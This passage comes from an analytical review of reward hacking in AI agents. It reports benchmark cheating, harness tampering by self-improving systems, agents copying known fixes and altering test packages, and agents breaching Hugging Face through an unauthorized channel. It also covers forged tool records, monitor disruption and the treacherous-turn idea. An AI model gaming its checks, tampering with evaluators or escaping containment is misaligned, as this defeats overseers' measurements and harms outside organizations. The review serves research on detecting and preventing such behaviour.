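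| All four | 0.8 percent |

Together, the changes reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent. Task success fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. If each change had independently removed its own share of exploits, the exploit rate would have been 1.3 percent, so the combination worked slightly better than that.

The large reduction is more reliable than the small differences between models. Thaman ran ten instances of each six-step task family per model, so one flagged step would be 1.7 percent of a family's steps. Some reported rates for single families are as low as 0.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that sample. The newest models in the experiment also date from 2025.

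### When the answer is on the internet

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that someone has already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the solution. In June 2026 Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared the same models with and without such access for the coding-tool company Cursor. The strict version removed the software's edit history and blocked almost all internet traffic. These are the scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks:

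| Model | Standard access | Strict access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting | 87.1 percent | 73.0 percent |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7 percent | 54.0 percent |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but its own model lost the most.

An automated auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful runs. Those runs account for about 55 points of its score of 87.1, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those bugs without looking up the fix. The drop in score therefore greatly understates how often it retrieved fixes.

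*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for an unnamed frontier model. On 351 of the tasks it solved, the model had copied the published solution from GitHub. After the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues then blocked all network access except the connection to the model. Unable to download a fix, some agents instead altered software packages that the tests relied on. The code they submitted did not show these changes. The researchers now copy only the submitted code into a fresh system and grade it there, which leaves the altered packages behind.

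A clean grading system doesn't prevent gaming. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from the revised benchmark and found that in 23 of them, code could pass the tests without doing the job. One program that was supposed to rewrite database queries contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The audit counted exploitable tasks and did not measure how often agents exploit them when simply asked for a working program.

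Agents can game a score without access to the tests. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents whose training rewarded correctly formatted searches and correct final answers. Some agents learned to search without using the results, and their reasoning and answers stayed the same even when the search results were meaningfully changed. Every search was permitted, so a permission setting would not have prevented this. Ma and colleagues instead made the reward depend on whether the agent used the evidence it found.

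### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman also joined the steps into chains of up to seven, where each step depended on the results of earlier ones. The average exploit rate was low in chains of one or two steps, increased somewhat up to four, rose sharply to 8.1 percent at five, and then levelled off.

Part of this rise could occur without any change in the agents' behaviour, because Thaman counted each chain as one observation and a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. A constant rate of 1.7 percent per step would lead to cheating in 8.1 percent of five-step chains. It would not produce the sudden jump, which Thaman attributes to the tasks' design. In every task family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is correct. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from that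 of hidden checks, and it included only five chains of each length per model.

Harder tasks raised the exploit rate for all 13 models. Thaman made the tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and more checks, without adding any new way to cheat. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. Cheating in Chicago's schools also became more common where honest success was harder.

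Zhong and colleagues found the opposite with their altered tests, where models cheated more on the easier tasks. The two results are compatible. Extra difficulty made honest work less attractive in Thaman's tasks, but honest work could never pass the altered tests. There, extra difficulty may only have made the software harder to understand, and an agent has to understand some of it to cheat.

Agents also cheated more when Zhong and colleagues let them resubmit after a failure. The cheating rate on the contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 percent, and the average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

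### Agents that revise their own software

A coding agent's edits usually disappear when its test ends, but a self-improving agent keeps them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examined published runs of five such systems, which keep the versions that score well. It used the language model GPT 5.6 Luna to judge whether each revision had compromised how the system runs, scores, selects or records its versions.

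The auditor flagged 18 percent of the revisions by the system AFlow, 30 percent by ScientistOne, 63 percent by DGM, 74 percent by HyperAgents and 85 percent by ADAS. Flagged revisions were often among the ancestors of a run's best agent. In the paper's example, two lines hidden among many harmless edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the system saves it.

An edit like this also helps the version that contains it survive, because the system keeps the versions with the highest recorded scores. Selection can therefore favour tampering even if the model that wrote the edit made an honest mistake.

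These percentages are not comparable with the rates on single tasks. The audit's definition of tampering includes missing records and wrongly attributed results, whether or not the change raised a score. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If these false alarms were independent, a revision with ten harmless edits would have a 48 percent chance of at least one. AFlow's 18 percent could therefore consist largely of false alarms, but ADAS's 85 percent is harder to explain that way.

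### Instructions and what agents regard as forbidden

Telling an agent not to cheat sometimes has little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR's June 2025 report. With the original instructions, 80 percent of runs involved reward hacking. The rate stayed at 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", fell to 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack", and rose to 95 percent when METR asked the agent to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

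More specific instructions had much larger effects in *ImpossibleBench*. On the short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of runs under a loose prompt and in 1 percent under a strict one with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. On the larger software tasks, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

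Giving agents an explicit way to give up reduced cheating more than METR's added sentences did. When agents could end the task by asking for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. METR told agents what to avoid but not what to do if they got stuck, which may be one reason the added sentences had so little effect.

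The experiments don't establish whether agents knew that what they did was forbidden. In Thaman's tests, agents explicitly justified 72 percent of the exploits for which their reasoning was visible, typically by saying that the shortcut was efficient or practical. Thaman's instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring, so some of these agents may have considered the shortcut legitimate. NIST deliberately defines cheating without reference to what the model believed, because an unintended solution spoils a measurement either way.

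The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set explicit limits on what agents could do in its cybersecurity tests. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), AISI used a language model to search the test records for actions outside those limits. All five models tested attempted some, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems other than the target. The Decoder reported that the rates in 475 runs ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

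When AISI asked about these actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models had considered beforehand whether an action would be cheating and then taken it, so misunderstanding explains at most some of the cases.

AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and other results are mixed. In Jain's tests, newer Claude models gained more from open access than older ones, but newer GPT models did not. Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, which is newer still, and it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. Their setup differed from Jain's, however.

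A single model's rate of cheating can also vary greatly with the task. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The same model gained almost nothing from open access in Jain's tests.

Most of these figures come from tests, and some test designers deliberately give agents unusual access. The test in *From Rebound to Remedy* lets a model write to its evaluator, but the paper does not claim that production coding systems usually allow this. For evidence from ordinary use, Rogero cites a study in which the research organization Transluce looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened review processes. Nearly 2 percent of the coding sessions in one collection contained severe cases.

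### Tests that reached real systems

An agent can also reach more than its designers believe. In one of AISI's security tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

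In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, while taking cybersecurity tests. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) summarizes the accounts published by OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent investigators. Faced with difficult or impossible tasks, the agents searched for solutions, found exposed login credentials and shared their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages over an unauthorized channel, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

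Rogero, citing a conference presentation on the incident, reports that OpenAI's agents had exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first using it to pass messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company withdrew the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses, but continued training. Within days the agents found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

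The agents were apparently looking for answers to their tests when they broke into Hugging Face's server. Taking answers from a server leaves the evaluator intact, so the intrusion was answer retrieval rather than tampering, but it did far more harm than editing a test file would have. A causal diagram of the tests as OpenAI designed them would have contained no path from the agents to Hugging Face.

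Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report in July 2026 on three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Rogero cites this report and the OpenAI incident to argue that designers usually cannot prevent every form of cheating.

Ozer and colleagues recommend that designers of such tests map everything an agent can reach, including shared caches and logging systems. An agent that isn't meant to have internet access may still reach the internet through software the designers trust. They also recommend that a person approve any action that could affect an outside system. In their simulation, network isolation alone reduced outside incidents by about a quarter, while combining it with stronger credentials, monitoring and authorization reduced them by 88 percent. These figures depend on probabilities the researchers assumed, so they don't measure how real agents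 behave.

AISI had its own incident during a test in which it had deliberately given agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. The institute then discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

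## How far failures of limited systems carry over to agents with more reach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do far more than the systems in older examples of proxy failure, such as news rankers that promote clickbait, forecasts that change what they forecast, and advertising systems that optimize for clicks. People often argue from these examples that if simple programs already game their metrics, capable agents with more reach will do the same or worse.

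That argument claims that the proxy will diverge from the true goal, that the divergence will take the form of tampering, and that the harm will be larger. Suppose the order-only ranker has put empty teasers at the top of the news page every day for a year. That record bears on each claim differently.

The record is good evidence that clicks can diverge from how well informed readers are, since this happened even though the program could only reorder ten headlines. An agent that maximizes the same readers' clicks has the same flaw, whatever else it can do, because it can still promote the teasers. The evidence is weaker for an agent with a different proxy, because clicks being a poor measure of news doesn't show that passing tests is a poor measure of software.

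The record contains no evidence about tampering, because the ranker could not alter the log. It can show how the bad rankings harmed readers, but not what harm an agent could do by means other than ordering the list.

An engineer might predict from the ranker's code that it would edit the log if it could, because it always picks the option with the highest predicted count. That prediction may be right, but a year of bad front pages adds no evidence for it. Researchers can't yet reliably read such a rule from a language model's parameters, so predictions about trained agents depend much more on how those agents behave.

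### What the failures have in common

John and colleagues give a general reason to expect failures to carry over. In their account, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. The regulator can be a government, a market, a brain circuit or a population of peahens choosing mates, and the agents need not intend anything.

Their opening example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid a bounty for dead rats and later, as the corpses piled up, for tails alone. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for their tails. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. Someone who could only choose which existing rats to kill could have wasted the bounty, but could not have increased the number of rats.

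Pressure towards such failures arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and when the system contains enough causes of the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Agents then shift towards actions that raise only the proxy, which often require fewer resources. Write access to a log adds one more such action, so the second condition is easier to meet when an agent has more reach. John and colleagues hypothesize that as a system becomes more complex, the best action for the proxy is less often the best action for the goal, but they say this still needs rigorous testing.

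The account supports the claim about divergence much better than the claim about tampering. It lists both teaching to the test and reward tampering as proxy failures, and because it treats them as one phenomenon, it can't predict which will occur. It also allows that a proxy under pressure may not fail. When every school inflates its grades, for example, the grades may still rank pupils correctly. Competition can also limit failure, since a company that keeps rewarding useless indicators may go bankrupt.

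Some commentators on the paper proposed examples in which the proxy was poor from the start. In response, John and colleagues distinguished open failure, in which a proxy is inadequate for reasons unrelated to its optimization, from closed failure, in which optimization makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may still help in open failure but tends to do harm in closed failure. If clicks never tracked informed readers, the news page is an open failure, and it gives little reason to expect that a stronger optimizer would make clicks a worse measure. To find out which kind of failure it has, the publisher would need to compare how well clicks tracked informed readers before and after the ranker began to use them.

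Another commentator, Mihnea Moldoveanu, attributes proxy failure to agents that are more sophisticated than their regulators. Suppose a salesperson's quarterly commission is 10 percent on the first $1 million of sales, 15 percent on the next million and 20 percent on the rest. Sales of $4 million spread evenly over a year earn $400,000, but the same sales booked in a single quarter earn $650,000. Moldoveanu adds that the salesperson could manipulate the revenue figures so that more sales count towards the bonus than the company registers. In this example, the salesperson moves from gaming to tampering as they become more resourceful. John and colleagues reply that proxy failure doesn't require sophisticated agents, and that sophistication can also reduce it, as when athletes' organizations ban doping.

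Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers raise a different problem in their commentary. A child told to put the tablet down may lay it on the table and keep watching videos. The parent's request was clear, and the child misunderstood it on purpose. Ullman and Bridgers argue that the theory doesn't cover such cases. John and colleagues are unsure whether it should, because they want proxies to be single numbers that fit the mathematics of optimization.

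The order-only ranker has no representation of what the publisher meant, so it can't knowingly disregard that intention. A language model can often work out what a user meant. The model might therefore be more faithful than the ranker, or it might exploit the wording anyway. The ranker's record gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Why a locked till proves nothing about the cashier

Suppose a shop manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new cashier would steal from an open till. The manager keeps the till locked for a year and no money goes missing. An honest cashier and a thief would both have produced this record, so the probability is still 20 percent. If the till had been open, 250 days without a theft would have lowered the probability to about 2 percent, assuming a thief would steal on 1 percent of days.

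Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a causal quantity as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same data must also agree on that quantity. Suppose one ranker would edit the log at every opportunity and another never would. If neither has write access, they produce identical records, so those records can't identify how often a ranker would tamper if it had access.

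Pearl and Bareinboim also ask when researchers can transport a result, meaning apply a causal effect measured in one population to another. In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight it by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

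Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is age. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* refers to New York, and the sum runs over all ages.

The same formula works for agents if the rate of tampering at each level of task difficulty stays constant. Suppose an agent with write access edits its score in 2 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of the test tasks are easy, it tampers in 3.6 percent of tests. If 30 percent of its tasks in ordinary use are easy, the formula predicts that it will tamper in 7.6 percent of them overall.

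The prediction fails if difficulty only stands in for the real cause. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. New Yorkers might score differently because they are older, or because they learn languages earlier in life. The first explanation may call for an adjustment and the second does not, but the data can look the same under both. Task difficulty may also be a stand-in, since it had opposite effects on cheating in the tests by Thaman and by Zhong and colleagues. The real cause may be how promising honest work and cheating each look to the agent, and difficulty affects both.

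Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by adding a marker to a causal diagram for each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. A variable without a marker is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. If every variable has a marker, the first setting offers no information about the second.

A limited system's failures can help predict tampering by an agent with more reach only if the two systems choose between honest work and tampering in the same way when they can do either. This is implausible if the first is a ranker that sorts by predicted clicks and the second is a language model that has learned from human writing and further training. It is more plausible for a single agent before and after it gains a permission, but even then someone must have observed the agent with a comparable permission.

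Giving an agent more reach also adds arrows to the causal diagram, such as one from write access to edits of the log. Researchers using Pearl and Bareinboim's method can start from this larger diagram, but they then have to mark the edits as a variable whose mechanism may differ between the limited system and the agent with more reach. They therefore can't use the limited system's data to estimate how often the agent edits the log, and have to measure that rate in a setting where the agent has write access.

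Even a test with open access may mislead if the later agent is more capable. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang link their conjectured capability threshold to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. If such a threshold exists, tests below it could all find no attacks on the evaluator, and those results would not apply above it. They also propose estimating how much the score drives an agent by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation. They treat the estimate as a measure of behaviour, not a fixed property of the agent's design, so it too may change between settings.

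### Training on small hacks and testing for larger ones

In 2024, Denison and colleagues directly tested whether models rewarded for mild gaming would go on to do something worse, using a curriculum of tasks that offered increasingly serious opportunities for gaming. According to Ozer and colleagues, the models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of those.

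The result is evidence that a habit of gaming can spread to tampering. The rate is hard to use because the researchers designed the curriculum to produce this escalation. It is also out of date, since agents in more recent tests have tampered more often without such a curriculum.

Later experiments used broader measures of bad behaviour. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models on short example conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its work will be scored, often on tasks unrelated to computers. The models then exploited the scoring in unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. Because the models were imitating written examples, they may have learned to play a character who cheats, which differs from discovering through trial and error that cheating raises their scores.

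*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned by trial and error, during reinforcement learning, to hack the tests in programming tasks. As training went on, it more often deceived users about its tools and sabotaged oversight. Both behaviours became less common in a baseline model, so reinforcement learning by itself is less likely to have caused the increase. Sabotaging oversight is closer to tampering than most behaviours measured in this research.

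The research group EleutherAI built a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and trained models on some of the exploits. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family then made more use of exploits they hadn't been trained on, whether or not they were asked to hack. Models from the Qwen family did so only when asked, so they had apparently become better at hacking without becoming more inclined to do it.

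EleutherAI's exploits include both gaming, such as adding a comment that the checker rewards, and tampering, such as altering the inputs the checker uses to compute the right answers. A higher overall exploit rate would therefore not by itself show that gaming had led to tampering. To show that, researchers would have to train models only on gaming exploits and test them only on tampering exploits.

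### Anthropic's result and an attempt to repeat it

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack real training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Ozer and colleagues give the rate of attempted sabotage in one test involving safety research as 12 percent.

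Researchers outside Anthropic did not have Claude's parameters or Anthropic's training environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the design with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They report the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the models on programming problems in an environment with three known weaknesses. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first learned about the hacks from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

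All four models learned to hack under most settings when the instructions described the weaknesses. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. These are the results for the Olmo models that learned from documents, with the average taken over the whole set of misalignment tests:

| Training run | Average rate of misalignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
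|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 percent | 4 percent | 65 percent |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 percent | 9 percent | 25 percent |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |

The model with the highest average disrupted the monitor least often, so the average is a poor guide to tampering. Most of the increase came from the colleague test. Two runs of the same model could also differ widely when only the random starting conditions changed.

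Not all of this misalignment came from hacking. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison copies of the models, using the same reinforcement learning with the weaknesses removed. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison copy. The result for the smaller one was less clear because its comparison copy had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and instructions, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack but became significantly less misaligned.

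Measurement may explain part of the disagreement with Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues found that the original scoring method sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion from open models as misaligned, so they replaced it with one that requires clear signs of bad intent. Small changes in training may matter too. In one pair of runs, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model led to more hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning, and the researchers suspect that such hacking spreads less to other behaviour.

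The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Telling one hacking model that it was under evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave well. The samples were small, and Golechha and colleagues are not confident in the effect. If the effect is real, the way models choose differs between tests and ordinary use, and reweighting test results by task difficulty would not correct for that.

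Neither Anthropic's study nor the attempt to repeat it is a clean test of the step from gaming to tampering, because the rewarded hacks already included tampering. One hack ends the program early with a code that signals success, and another adds a file that changes how the testing software behaves. Both studies therefore test what else a model will do when it already interferes with the evaluator in one setting.

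Golechha and colleagues call their models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of people. They argue that findings are more likely to carry over if the model acquired its fault in roughly the way a future system would. This is Pearl and Bareinboim's requirement applied to training. The process that produces the behaviour has to be similar in both cases.

### Evidence for larger harm

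Whether misbehaviour becomes more harmful is a separate question, because a model can rewrite a test file without having any goal beyond a passing score. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of reward-seeking models that found no evidence that the models pursued reward beyond the current episode or generally tried to preserve themselves. Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward assumes that the agent plans for the long term, so experiments of this kind don't yet support the argument.

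The Hugging Face intrusion shows that ordinary score-seeking can harm outsiders when agents reach their systems. Ozer and colleagues add that agents trying to conceal what they were doing succeeded in forging records of their own tool use in about 7 percent of attempts. Forging those records was tampering, unlike the search for answers.

The table groups the main kinds of deployed case by the claims they support. It includes people who are held to targets, who have had access to their own records for much longer than AI agents have.

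| Deployed case | What it could affect | Divergence | Tampering | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker or advertising system that chooses among supplied items | Which items people see | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender or forecaster whose output changes people | Tastes, decisions and outcomes | Yes | No, if it can't alter its records | Partly, with much of the evidence from simulations |
| Staff who record their own results | Their work and the records | Yes | Yes, for people | Yes, for people |
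| Coding agent with access to its tests | Code, tests and scores | Yes | Yes | Little, if the damage stays inside the workspace |
| Agent with a route to outside systems | Other organizations' data and servers | Yes | Partly, through forged records | Yes |
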